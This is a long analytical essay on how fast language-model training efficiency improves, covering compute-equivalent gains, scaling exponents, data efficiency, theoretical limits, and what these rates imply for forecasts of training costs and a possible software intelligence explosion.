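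Reasoning models also use more compute per answer. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the gain came from this extra thinking and half from the training. If the halves are equal on a logarithmic scale, the training alone contributed only about a factor of 3. In a discussion of MIRI's catch-up rate, its author compared reasoning training to the transformer, as a new method that deserves full credit, but acknowledged that the comparison may be unfair when newer models use much more compute to answer.

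The extra compute needed for longer answers can cancel what reasoning training saves. Training a network of 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. To get a tenfold gain by pretraining alone, the developer would need ten times the compute and, with the best split between parameters and data, a network about 3.3 times as large. Reasoning training avoids nearly all of that extra training compute, saving about 10^25 FLOP. But if an ordinary answer has 500 tokens and a reasoning answer has 15 times as many, each reasoning answer takes about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP more than an answer from the larger network. The extra compute cancels the saving after about nine billion answers, which a service with hundreds of millions of users can reach within weeks.

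### Why post-training has no clean rate

Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for post-training. Epoch AI's survey found only one estimate of a yearly trend, an informal and unexplained figure of threefold a year in Anthropic's safety policy. The other estimates are for individual methods, usually 5- to 30-fold on the benchmarks where they help. Multiplying them would ignore overlap between methods, and nobody has a record of how often such methods appear.

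Even with complete data, the early gains from reinforcement learning would be a poor guide to later ones. Amodei noted in early 2025 that spending $1 million on reinforcement learning instead of $100,000 was enough for huge improvements. When it takes up 1 percent of training compute, a tenfold increase in it adds only 9 percent to the total, so almost all of the resulting improvement looks algorithmic. When it takes up half, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and most of the improvement looks like the effect of compute. The measured rate of algorithmic progress would therefore fall as reinforcement learning's share grew, even if the method worked as well as before.

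According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, compute for reasoning training grew about tenfold every few months between o1 and its successor o3. Once it makes up a large share of total training compute, it can grow only as fast as that total, about 4 times a year.

### When no amount of compute is equivalent

A compute-equivalent gain exists only if the old method could reach the new performance with enough compute. Suppose that its benchmark score S follows

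S = S_max / (1 + (C₀/C)^k)

where S_max is the highest score it can approach, C₀ is the compute at which it gets half of that, and k sets how steeply the score rises. The compute needed for a score of S is then

C = C₀ × (S / (S_max − S))^(1/k)

Suppose S_max is 60 percent, k is 0.5, and a model trained with compute C₀ scores 30 percent. A new method that scores 50 percent with the same compute has a gain of 25, and one that scores 59 percent has a gain of about 3,500. The formula gives no finite gain for a score of 60 percent or more.

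In practice, researchers don't know S_max. If they assumed that the old method's score could rise to 100 percent, with the same k, they would calculate a plausible-looking gain of about 19 for a new method that scores 65 percent, even though the old method could never have reached that score. Epoch AI also notes that there isn't enough text for a frontier pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4's, so very large equivalents describe runs that nobody could carry out.

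A model that accepts only text cannot describe a photograph, however much text it trains on, but reasoning training is harder to classify. One commenter objected to Byrnes's fifth category because a small model with reinforcement learning can match a larger one without it, which is what a compute-equivalent gain measures. The objection holds for questions the larger model can answer. For long proofs or programming projects that older models almost never completed, nobody knows whether more pretraining would have been enough. Amodei avoids the problem by treating reasoning training as a separate "paradigm" and leaving it out of his discussion of compute multipliers.

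### Cheaper to run or cheaper to train

Byrnes began his post with three estimates that seem to confirm one another: compute halving every 8 months from Ho and colleagues, every 6 months from Amodei, and every 7.5 months from a third study. But the third one is about the cost of using models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined prices from April 2024 to late 2025 with the number of tokens each model needed to complete a benchmark. They then fitted

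ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(S / (1 − S)) + β₂t

Here S is the benchmark score as a fraction and t is the date in years, so the price of a given score falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. Among models that set a new record for price or score, this price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on graduate-level science questions and 11.7 a year on competition mathematics.

To isolate the effect of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which sell at close to cost because anyone can host them. Prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both benchmarks. Dividing by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware left annual declines of 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold, with intervals from about 1.4 to 8. This adjustment assumes that the cost of computation falls 30 percent a year. Byrnes cites Epoch AI for a 30 percent annual rise in computation per dollar, which is a factor of only 1.3 and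 would leave a decline of about 3.5-fold.

The choice of models matters more. Across all the open models, including those that set no record, the hardware-adjusted rate was 1.9 for mathematics and 0.85, or no measurable progress, for science. The rate also rose with ability, as prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of science scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

A model can take less compute to run even as training becomes less efficient. Under the corrected Hoffmann law, a model half the optimal size for 10^21 FLOP of training can match the optimal model's loss if it trains on about 150 billion tokens instead of 60 billion. It uses half the compute per answer but about a quarter more in training. Distillation can also reduce the compute needed to run a model.

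Training improvements often make models cheaper to run too. Amodei cites Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which outscored the original GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks 15 months later at about a tenth of the price. That is equivalent to a 6.3-fold price drop per year, but it includes the effects of cheaper chips and any change in profit margins. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, because newer models are larger and write much longer chains of reasoning.

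## Is there a ceiling on generic improvements?

People who expect generic improvements to run out, as Nesov does, could mean that the total gain has an upper limit, because any given task and dataset require some minimum amount of compute. They could mean that returns diminish, so each year's gain is smaller than the last. Or they could mean only that little remains to find within the present design, a transformer that learns by gradient descent to predict text, and that a new design might allow more improvements.

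Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others. Suppose that methods improve threefold this year and that each later year's gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, is 20 percent smaller than the one before. The total then never exceeds 243-fold. If year n instead brings 1/n of the first year's gain on the same scale, progress slows more sharply at first, but the total has no limit. It reaches only 25-fold after ten years and about 300-fold after a hundred, but it keeps growing. A few years of slowing progress therefore don't show that there is a ceiling.

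### Limits that nobody can pass

Some upper limit certainly exists. Chinchilla used about 4 × 10^11 FLOP for each of its 1.4 trillion training tokens. A method that still read every token, but did only one operation on each, would need 400 billion times less compute. At threefold a year, developers would get there in about 24 years. Nobody expects a method that efficient, so the real limit is probably much closer, unless a better learner could skip most of the text. (The limit also assumes that the "method" doesn't already contain the finished parameters, since it would then need no training at all.)

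In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes points out two nearer limits, that chips can't be more than 100 percent busy and that a number can't take up less than one bit. A developer running chips at 40 percent utilization with 8-bit arithmetic could gain at most a factor of 2.5 × 8, or 20, even if the chips sped up in proportion to the bits saved. At a threefold improvement each year, that gain would take less than three years. But these limits apply to hardware tuning, and a better learning method could still reduce the number of operations.

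The irreducible loss also does not limit gains in compute efficiency. Under the corrected Hoffmann law, Chinchilla's loss is 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible, so no method could lower it by more than about 8 percent. But with the old method, halving the reducible part takes about 49 times Chinchilla's compute, and halving it again takes about 2,400 times Chinchilla's compute. A new method that used only Chinchilla's compute would have a compute-equivalent gain of 49 if it achieved the first halving, or 2,400 if it achieved both. The gain grows without limit as the target loss approaches 1.82.

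### Does the data set the slope?

A better argument for limits is that the scaling exponent may depend on the data and not on the method. If so, new methods can't make the scaling curve any steeper.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu found the first broad evidence for this in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained networks on larger and larger parts of a dataset, looked for the best network size for each part, and plotted error against the amount of data. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

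| Task | Methods compared | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | LSTMs with two and four layers, recurrent highway networks | 0.066 for all three |
| Predicting characters | Plain gradient descent, Adam | 0.094, 0.095 |
| Recognizing speech | Deep Speech 2, an attention-based network | 0.30 for both |
| Classifying images | ResNets of different sizes | 0.35 |

The exponent varied widely between tasks but hardly at all between methods. Recurrent highway networks are built quite differently from LSTMs, but their loss fell at the same rate. Better methods only shifted the whole curve down. Adam, for example, lowered the character-level loss by about 5 percent at every size.

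Halving the loss takes about 39,000 times as much data with an exponent of 0.066, but would take only four times as much with an exponent of 0.5, a value common in earlier theory. Hestness and colleagues therefore thought that improving the exponent could bring "immense" gains, but they hadn't found anything that improved it.

Their exponents are for data, however, and the exponents for compute can differ. The best size for a two-layer LSTM grew as the 0.69 power of the amount of data, and for a four-layer LSTM as the 0.78 power. If compute is proportional to parameters times data, the two-layer network's loss falls slightly faster with compute, although both networks have the same exponent for data. This would increase the two-layer network's advantage by a factor of only about 1.8 over five orders of magnitude of compute. The study also didn't include any transformers, so its results don't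 contradict the steeper curve that Gundlach and colleagues later measured for the transformer.

### Why data might have this effect

There are two main explanations of how the data could determine the exponent. One is geometric. A photograph may have a million pixels, but photographs of one face turning and nodding vary in only two ways. The number of ways in which data can vary is its intrinsic dimension, d. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, start from the idea that a network fills in the gaps between its training examples:

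1. With D examples spread over d dimensions, the distance from a new case to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d).
2. If the network draws straight lines between examples, its error is proportional to the square of that distance.
3. The loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so it shrinks as D^(−4/d).

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derived the same exponent, 4/d, for the number of parameters. Ten times as much data would lower the reducible loss by 90 percent if the data manifold had four dimensions, but by only about 21 percent if it had 40.

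Bahri and colleagues tested the prediction with data from an artificial "teacher" network, whose number of inputs they could choose, and the exponents closely matched 4/d. The match was less clear on real photographs. Adding noise to the photographs changed the exponent a lot, but merging 100 categories into fewer did not. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the task.

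But d in this theory is the dimension of the data as the trained network represents it, and a different network could represent the same data in fewer dimensions. Wider networks had higher exponents up to a certain width, and learned features scaled noticeably better than random ones. Bahri and colleagues suggest that automated searches for better designs could target the exponent. Their theory therefore supports a limit for networks that represent data in similar ways, but not for all possible methods.

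Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer the other explanation. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, which it learns in order of how often they are useful. If the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)), then a network that has mastered the first n skills has a remaining loss proportional to

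Σ k^(−(1+α)), summed over k > n, which is approximately n^(−α)/α

The exponent α depends only on how common the skills are. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy datasets. For large language models, they tentatively found that skill frequencies roughly follow a power law with the right exponent.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives this distribution of skills from a model of how data points cluster, instead of assuming it. It also suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel.

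The skill model also suggests how much a better learner could gain. Suppose a network must see 1,000 examples of a skill to learn it. A method that needs only 100 would use a tenth of the data at every scale. If a learner needs at least one example of each skill, the largest possible gain is a factor of 1,000. Gaining more would require learning some skills without any examples, as a child who understands addition can add two numbers she has never seen together. A method that worked out rare skills from common ones could change the scaling exponent.

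### How much a constant factor is worth

A new method that doesn't change the scaling exponent α has the same gain at every compute budget. That gain is (a/b)^(1/α), where a/b is the ratio of the old method's reducible loss to the new one's at equal compute. The corrected Hoffmann law implies an exponent of 0.178 for compute, so cutting reducible loss by 10 percent at every budget gives a gain of 1.8 times, and halving it gives a gain of 49 times.

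The theories of the exponent don't put a limit on total progress. They imply that the gain from one idea won't grow as developers use more compute, but they allow any number of further ideas. Twenty independent improvements of 1.3 times each would multiply to a gain of about 190 times without changing the exponent. Any further progress of this kind depends on how many such improvements remain, which the theories don't predict.

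If some designs do change the exponent, past progress is an even weaker guide. Forethought compares two views of where improvements come from. If improvements work equally well at every scale, researchers are searching a single set of ideas, and the historical rate shows how fast they find good ones. If the important improvements depend on scale, larger budgets keep opening up new sets of ideas that nobody has searched. These improvements also become easier to notice as scale grows. If nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would stand out at today's scale, because it might need 100 times less compute than an LSTM, where a good one needs 1,000 times less. On this view, a shortage of new ideas at one scale is weak evidence of a shortage at the next, but progress with a fixed amount of compute could be slower than the historical rate.

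### Buying data with compute

Researchers have had little reason to use data sparingly while it was plentiful. This is changing because pretraining compute grows fourfold each year, while the amount of web text grows by only about 3 percent. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for the best way to train on a small, fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text and networks of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, far larger than usual for so little text.

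The standard approach, repeating the text and enlarging the network, soon stopped helping because the networks began to memorize the text. The largest network did worse than the one with 600 million parameters. Weight decay prevents much of this memorization. The larger networks needed about 30 times the usual amount, and with it the loss kept falling as the networks grew. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks that start from different random values, gave a further gain.

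| Recipe | Estimated lowest loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated text, larger networks | 3.75 | 1 |
| The same with much more weight decay | 3.43 | 2.3 |
| Ensembles of such networks | 3.17 | 5.2 |

The last two rows are extrapolations to infinitely large networks, and the final row also assumes infinitely many of them. The best ensemble the team trained, five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, had a data efficiency of 3.75. If each network made 16 passes through the text, training them took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 10,000 times the compute for training one network on 200 million tokens under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

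Whether this counts as a generic improvement depends on how much text is available. On these 200 million tokens, the standard recipe never gets below 3.75, so no amount of compute lets it match the better ones, and their compute-equivalent gain has no finite value. A developer with unlimited text would save compute by training on more of it. Nesov's procedure excludes this kind of gain by requiring a dataset too large to use up.

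The results fit the view that the data determines the exponent. As the amount of text grew, loss fell at nearly the same rate for all three recipes, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. Kim and colleagues therefore predict about the same fivefold saving for much larger datasets. However, they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens, and each point on the ensemble curve already comes from two extrapolations.

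The extra networks aren't needed after training. A single network of 300 million parameters, trained on text generated by eight networks of the same size, kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement. In a test on mathematics, eight copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained on the same 4 billion tokens, together scored slightly higher than one copy trained on 73 billion. Part of that gain came from ordinary tuning, such as using smaller batches.

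Some methods reduce the data needed without using more compute. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained small models mostly on general web text, with only 4 million tokens on a target subject such as mathematics. Developers usually save such scarce text for last. Mixing general text back into this final stage, with the same number of training steps, had the same effect as up to about twice as much target text. Also showing the model some of the target text earlier raised this to as much as 4.8 times. For mathematics, lowering the learning rate only in the last tenth of training, instead of throughout, had the same effect as 28 times as much target text. This is a large gain from a setting that researchers have studied for years, although it applies only to the target text and to a model with 150 million parameters.

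### The evidence from human learning

People learn from far less text than any of these methods need. Dwarkesh Patel's essay on sample efficiency, now titled *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or around 200 million tokens before adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, about 50,000 to a million times as much.

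A larger network needs less data, and the brain, with about 100 trillion synapses, may be much larger than any current model. But Patel points out that scaling laws limit how far this can go. In a compute-optimal model, the size penalty is about as large as the data penalty. An infinitely large network would have no size penalty, so the data penalty could roughly double without raising the loss. With the corrected constants, this allows the amount of data to fall by a factor of

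(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = (1 + 0.366/0.348)^(1/0.366) ≈ 7

Patel uses the original constants and gets a factor of about 10. Developers often train smaller networks on more text than is optimal, and the saving is then larger, about 100-fold for a network with 6 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens. Including the fivefold saving from Kim and colleagues brings the two figures to about 35 and 500. These numbers are rough because the formula comes from networks that were small compared with their datasets. Even so, known methods seem to fall short of human data efficiency by a factor of at least 100, and probably much more.

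One objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, too little to store a frontier model's parameters, and that only 1 or 2 percent of it codes for proteins. (At two bits for each of its 3 billion base pairs, the genome holds less than 1 gigabyte.) Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings and learning goals, and the brain does the learning within a lifetime.

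If this is right, it strengthens the case that large generic improvements are possible, since a short set of instructions for learning is much like a training method. But the instructions may suit only the world in which people evolved. Expecting faces, solid objects and speech helps a newborn learn about human life, but might not help with learning from an arbitrary dataset. The instructions might therefore not meet a strict definition of a generic improvement, which requires gains on any text.

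Another objection is that people also learn from what they see and touch. Counting this brings Patel's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would close much of the gap. However, people who are blind or deaf from birth receive much less of this information and are no less intelligent in general. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes the same point, and also considers whether children learn efficiently because they can choose what to explore and ask about. In theory, a learner who always picked the most informative example could improve exponentially instead of by a power law, which might explain the entire gap. But what children choose doesn't look especially informative.

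The gap in compute is much smaller than the gap in data. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP. Training Llama 3 405B took 40 times that, and Grok 4 about 500 times. On these figures, a brain does around 5 × 10^15 FLOP for every word it hears or reads, 2,000 times as much as Llama 3 did for each token, although much of this goes into seeing and moving. This fits Nesov's suspicion that the brain makes up for a shortage of text with extra computation. The brain is good evidence that a learner can need thousands of times less text, but much weaker evidence for a similar saving in compute. Estimates of the brain's computation are also uncertain by orders of magnitude.

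### Sorting, multiplying and comparing

For some older problems in computer science, the limits are much clearer. Sorting a million items by inserting them into a list one by one can take 500 billion comparisons. Switching to merge sort, which dates from 1945, cuts this to at most 18.95 million, a 26,000-fold gain. Any method that sorts by comparing pairs needs at least log₂(1,000,000!), or about 18.5 million, comparisons in the worst case, so nobody can improve on merge sort by more than about 2.5 percent.

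The proof covers only methods that compare items in pairs. Radix sort puts numbers into bins digit by digit instead of comparing them, and it is often faster. So a different design did better even though researchers had exhausted the first one.

Most of the work in training a neural network is multiplying matrices. The method taught in schools takes about n³ multiplications for two matrices with n rows and columns, and for a long time nobody had a reason to think it could be improved. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applied to smaller and smaller blocks, his method reduces the number of multiplications by a factor of 3.8 for matrices with about a thousand rows and 14 for those with about a million. By 2024, the exponent had fallen from 3 to about 2.37, but the methods with the lowest exponents are only faster for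 matrices far larger than anyone uses.

Algorithms for some other problems have barely improved. The standard method for finding the fewest edits that turn one string of letters into another dates from around 1970 and takes time proportional to the square of the strings' length. Decades of later work have improved on it only slightly.

A long period without progress can therefore mean that a method is optimal, that nobody has found the better one, or that the better one needs a different design. We have a proof that shows which explanation is right for sorting, but nobody has a comparable proof for learning from text. A few slow years in optimizer research therefore can't show whether optimizers are near their limit.

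### Diminishing returns and growing effort

Progress can stay fast while good ideas get harder to find, if research effort grows quickly enough. Evidence from the NanoGPT speedrun is mixed on whether ideas are getting harder to find. METR models the growth rate of efficiency (A) as R × A^(−β), where R is research effort and a β above zero means that ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. If β is above zero and R is fixed, progress slows down. But if AI systems do the research and R grows in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(1−β), so progress speeds up whenever β is below 1.

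In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared the rate of software progress with the growth in the number of researchers to estimate which side of this line AI research is on. Software seems to be improving faster than research effort is growing. In their model, this means that progress would accelerate once AI systems could do all of the research.

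This conclusion also depends on uncertain estimates of the rate of progress. If developers got much of the measured progress by using existing methods at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, then research effort produced less of it, and returns to research are lower than they look. Eth and Davidson also recognize that a fixed number of chips would limit experiments and that training each new model could take months, though they think researchers could plausibly work around both problems. If generic improvements do have an upper limit, automating research would only mean reaching it sooner.

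### Putting a number on the room that is left

Few people have tried to estimate how much room is left. Forethought did so in a rough research note in March 2025:

1. Take 10^24 FLOP as the compute a person uses to learn over a lifetime.
2. Assume that a future model will need 10^29 FLOP. (Forethought called this model GPT-6, before OpenAI had released anything by that name, and got the number by extending the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4.)
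3. If each operation in the model is as useful as one in the brain, the model is five orders of magnitude less efficient than a person.
4. Add another four to ten orders of magnitude, because developers could improve on the brain. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and evolution searched blindly and had to work with living cells.

The result is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12. At a threefold improvement per year, developers would need 25 years to use up 12 orders of magnitude, so a ceiling that high would not slow them down for a long time.

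The upper part of the range is hard to believe. Twelve orders of magnitude would reduce the 10^29 FLOP run to 10^17 FLOP, which a single H100 could do in under two minutes at its peak speed. Fifteen would leave 10^14 FLOP, or one operation for each synapse in a human brain. Even at the low end, 9 orders of magnitude, one H100 at peak speed could train such a model in little more than a day.

The estimate also depends heavily on the starting point. If the comparison is Grok 4's training run instead of a hypothetical run of 10^29 FLOP, the gap in the third step shrinks from five orders of magnitude to 2.7, and the range becomes roughly 7 to 13. This assumes that Grok 4 learned roughly as much as a person does, which is hard to judge because it knows far more facts than anyone but lacks some abilities that most people have. Forethought also counts better data as software, so only part of its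 estimate concerns generic improvements.

### How quickly do researchers get close to the limit?

Byrnes ends his post with a dispute that predates large language models. One side, which he loosely associates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, believes that people working on a machine learning problem very quickly get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. On this view, only a new paradigm, which changes what they are trying to do, would allow much more improvement. The other side believes that every such problem has many possible improvements, which together take thousands of person-years to find and save orders of magnitude of compute.

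Byrnes mostly takes the first side. He expects a new kind of AI to replace language models eventually, and if researchers get close to its limits quickly, the step from a working prototype to superintelligence could be sudden. He thinks the history of language models supports his view. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the correction to compute-optimal training, better learning methods have contributed less than a factor of 10 since 2018. He calls this weak evidence and says he hasn't checked whether the history of image recognition fits.

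A low ceiling on generic improvements doesn't fit the evidence very well. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell at least 30-fold, even though all the networks were of the same general kind. In language modeling, speedrun contestants need about 30 times fewer operations than GPT-2's original recipe and still use a transformer, so OpenAI was not close to the limit for a network of that size in 2019. However, a threefold gain every year from 2012 to 2019 would have reached about 2,200-fold.

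## What follows for forecasts of training efficiency?

Modest differences between yearly rates become enormous when a forecaster compounds them. Training a model like Grok 4 takes about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or roughly 240,000 H100 chips working for 60 days at 40 percent utilization. The table shows how many chips the same 60-day job would take after five years at four of the published rates:

| Yearly fall in compute | What the rate covers | Five-year gain | Chips needed |
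|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24-fold | Newer methods on the same text (Patel and Han) | 3 | 83,000 |
| 1.6-fold | NanoGPT speedrun, averaged from GPT-2 | 10 | 23,000 |
| 3-fold | Published language models, 2012–2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 243 | 1,000 |
| 10-fold | All training, post-training included (Anson Ho's guess) | 100,000 | 2 or 3 |

In late 2031, only the largest developers could train such a model if progress follows the lowest rate, but anyone who can rent three chips could do so if it follows the highest.

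### Choosing a rate

Someone who wants to know when a small company could match today's best model needs a rate of catch-up progress. The directly observed rate is 10- to 16-fold a year, with a very wide spread. These figures include gains from better data, post-training and distillation, all of which the small company can use.

The estimates from families of models, 3.5- and 6-fold a year, are probably closest to the right rate for forecasting the best models, although nobody has measured that rate directly. The speedrun rate is too low for this purpose because it excludes gains from better data and post-training.

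Patel and Han's small-scale rates are the most relevant to progress with compute held fixed. They are 1.24-fold a year for methods alone and 1.57-fold a year for methods and data together. Neither rate includes reasoning training.

### Counting compute growth twice

Forecasters often multiply a rate of algorithmic progress by a separate forecast of compute growth. This goes wrong if part of the measured progress happened only because compute was growing. A simple way to write the problem is

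measured rate = m × g^s

Here m is the yearly gain from new methods at fixed compute, g is the yearly growth of training compute, and s sets how quickly the advantage of existing methods rises with compute. Suppose the measured rate is 3, compute grew 4.1-fold a year, and that growth accounted for half of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Then m and g^s are both 1.73, and s is 0.39.

Suppose that a shortage of chips or money slows compute growth to 1.5-fold a year. A forecaster who keeps the old rate of 3 multiplies it by 1.5 and expects effective compute to grow 4.5-fold a year, or about 1,850-fold in five years. But at this slower pace, existing methods contribute a factor of only 1.5^0.39, or 1.17, each year. The correct product is 1.73 × 1.17 × 1.5, or 3.04 a year, which is 260-fold in five years, so the first forecast is about seven times too high.

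If compute keeps growing 4.1-fold a year, the simple multiplication works as long as the forecaster also uses the old method's scaling curve to convert effective compute into performance.

### When compute stops growing

Suppose that training compute stops growing at 5 × 10^26 FLOP per model. If all past gains were scale-independent and researchers keep finding new ones at the same pace, training efficiency keeps tripling every year. After five years, the developer's models are as good as those that today's methods would produce with 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

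If the gains depended on scale, existing methods keep their advantage, but it stops growing. At a measured rate of 3-fold a year, new methods would give a five-year gain of 16-fold instead of 243-fold if half of the progress was due to growing compute. If the share was 88 percent, as Gundlach and colleagues found for progress up to 2023, the gain would be 1.9-fold. At a measured rate of 10-fold a year, the same shares give 316-fold and 4-fold instead of 100,000-fold.

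Forethought makes a similar comparison for the past, using the first version of the Gundlach paper. With compute growing as it did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the transformer. Forethought puts the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 28-fold at 10^17, which suggests around 60-fold at 10^18. That leaves about 2.6-fold for all other improvements over eight years, or one doubling every six years. A forecaster who uses the 13-month figure is therefore assuming that researchers will find another improvement as large as the transformer. The measured rate also depends on the choice of 10^18 FLOP, since switching from the LSTM to the transformer would give a much larger gain at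 a higher fixed budget.

A freeze on compute would not stop researchers from inventing new scale-dependent methods. For example, if somebody found a design that overtakes the transformer only above 10^25 FLOP, a developer frozen at 5 × 10^26 FLOP would immediately get the design's full advantage at that scale.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to post-training. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends strongly on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce the successes, and small models stop improving sooner, but it acknowledges that the evidence is inconclusive. In Epoch AI's February 2026 survey, Anson Ho points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Methods that only help when compute grows can't explain that, so Ho thinks better data is the likelier cause.

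### Returns to research effort

Constant compute matters most in the debate over whether AI systems could speed up AI research without more chips. If they could, better methods would make these systems smarter or more numerous, and they would then find still better methods, and so on. Researchers call the runaway version of this loop a software intelligence explosion.

Whether it runs away depends on the returns to research effort, r, defined by

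efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

If doubling all the research ever done doubles efficiency, r is 1. If it quadruples efficiency, r is 2. Doubling efficiency once therefore requires 2^(1/r) times as much cumulative research. When AI systems do all the research, doubling their efficiency also roughly doubles how much research they do each day. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

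times as long as the one before. Above r = 1 the doublings get faster, and below it they get slower. (In METR's model of the speedrun, r is 1/β. A β near zero would mean an enormous r, but METR measured it over a single halving of training time.)

Eth and Davidson work through two cases in which the first doubling takes a month. With r at 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but the first year still brings a gain of about 30-fold. With r at 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. These times add up to a finite total however many doublings follow, so the formula allows any number of doublings within about 80 days. Something outside the formula, such as a physical limit, would have to stop the process.

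To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson cite central estimates of 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming. They roughly estimate 4 for algorithms in general, dividing a median improvement of 28 percent a year by growth of about 7 percent a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. After allowing for post-training and new abilities, they put r for AI software at about 1 to 4. They then lower this to 0.5 to 2 for a world with constant hardware.

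### Why the two corrections pull apart

A faster measured rate raises r, because the same researchers must have achieved more. Scale-dependence lowers it, because some of what they seemed to achieve came from larger training runs. If research effort doubles every year, for example, the results are as follows:

| Share of progress due to growing compute | r if the measured rate is 3 a year | r if it is 10 a year |
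|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Half | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 88 percent | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Ho thinks the earlier estimates of r used too low a rate of progress, 3-fold a year instead of 10-fold, and that correcting this should raise them several-fold. But r depends on the logarithm of the rate, so if research effort is unchanged, going from 3 to 10 multiplies r by only 2.1. Attributing half of the progress to growing compute almost exactly cancels this increase.

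The growth of research effort is just as important and not much better known. Patel and Han's combined rate of 1.57 times a year gives an r of 0.65 if effort doubles every year, but 2.0 if it grows by 25 percent a year. So a low rate of progress doesn't by itself rule out an explosion.

Ho concludes that an explosion is less likely than it seemed before the survey, but that the need for training compute isn't a strong enough bottleneck to rule it out. Automated researchers might find many scale-independent improvements, or build much better environments for reinforcement learning. Ho suspects this is hard, since people would otherwise have done it already, but still puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at roughly 15 percent.

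Forethought argues that scale-dependence could move a forecast in either direction, because it lowers the estimate of past progress at fixed compute but also makes the past a less reliable guide. If an explosion began after developers had reached 10^32 FLOP, researchers might find many improvements that don't work at 10^27. This possibility is a good reason to widen a forecast's range but a weaker reason to raise its central estimate, because nobody knows how many such improvements there are, and with compute fixed at 10^32 FLOP, researchers would eventually use them up.

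### What forecasting models include

According to Ho, existing models of an explosion treat software progress as the result of research effort alone, or of research effort and the compute used for experiments. Ho knows of none that explicitly includes the growth of training compute. Eth and Davidson's reduction to 0.5–2 informally allows for this growth. One of their reasons for the reduction is that researchers may have been picking the easiest improvements at each new scale of hardware, which they couldn't do with fixed hardware. Halving their range again for scale-dependence would therefore partly count the same correction twice.

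The rate of software progress also affects forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which compared the compute needed for training with estimates based on biology, originally had a median of around 2050. Ho cites the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress. A newer model by Thomas Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, has only eight parameters and predicts that AI will automate 99 percent of AI research and development in about 2032.

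Some researchers think the models leave out other limits. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarizes a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, who argues that millions of automated researchers may be hard to use well, because somebody has to divide up their work and combine the results. The futurist Ramez Naam is more skeptical, and argues in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

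### Could data or training time stop the loop?

Much of the measured progress may come from better data, which automated researchers can't produce just by thinking of a better algorithm. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) concludes that data would slow an explosion without stopping it.

On this account, the amount of data is the least serious problem, because better software reduces the amount needed and researchers can reuse the same text in every experiment. Improving the quality of data is harder. Developers now do this by filtering human writing, paying experts for demonstrations, and building training tasks from software that people have written. Once AI systems are better than the experts, they would have to create better examples from scratch, for instance by thinking for a long time about each one.

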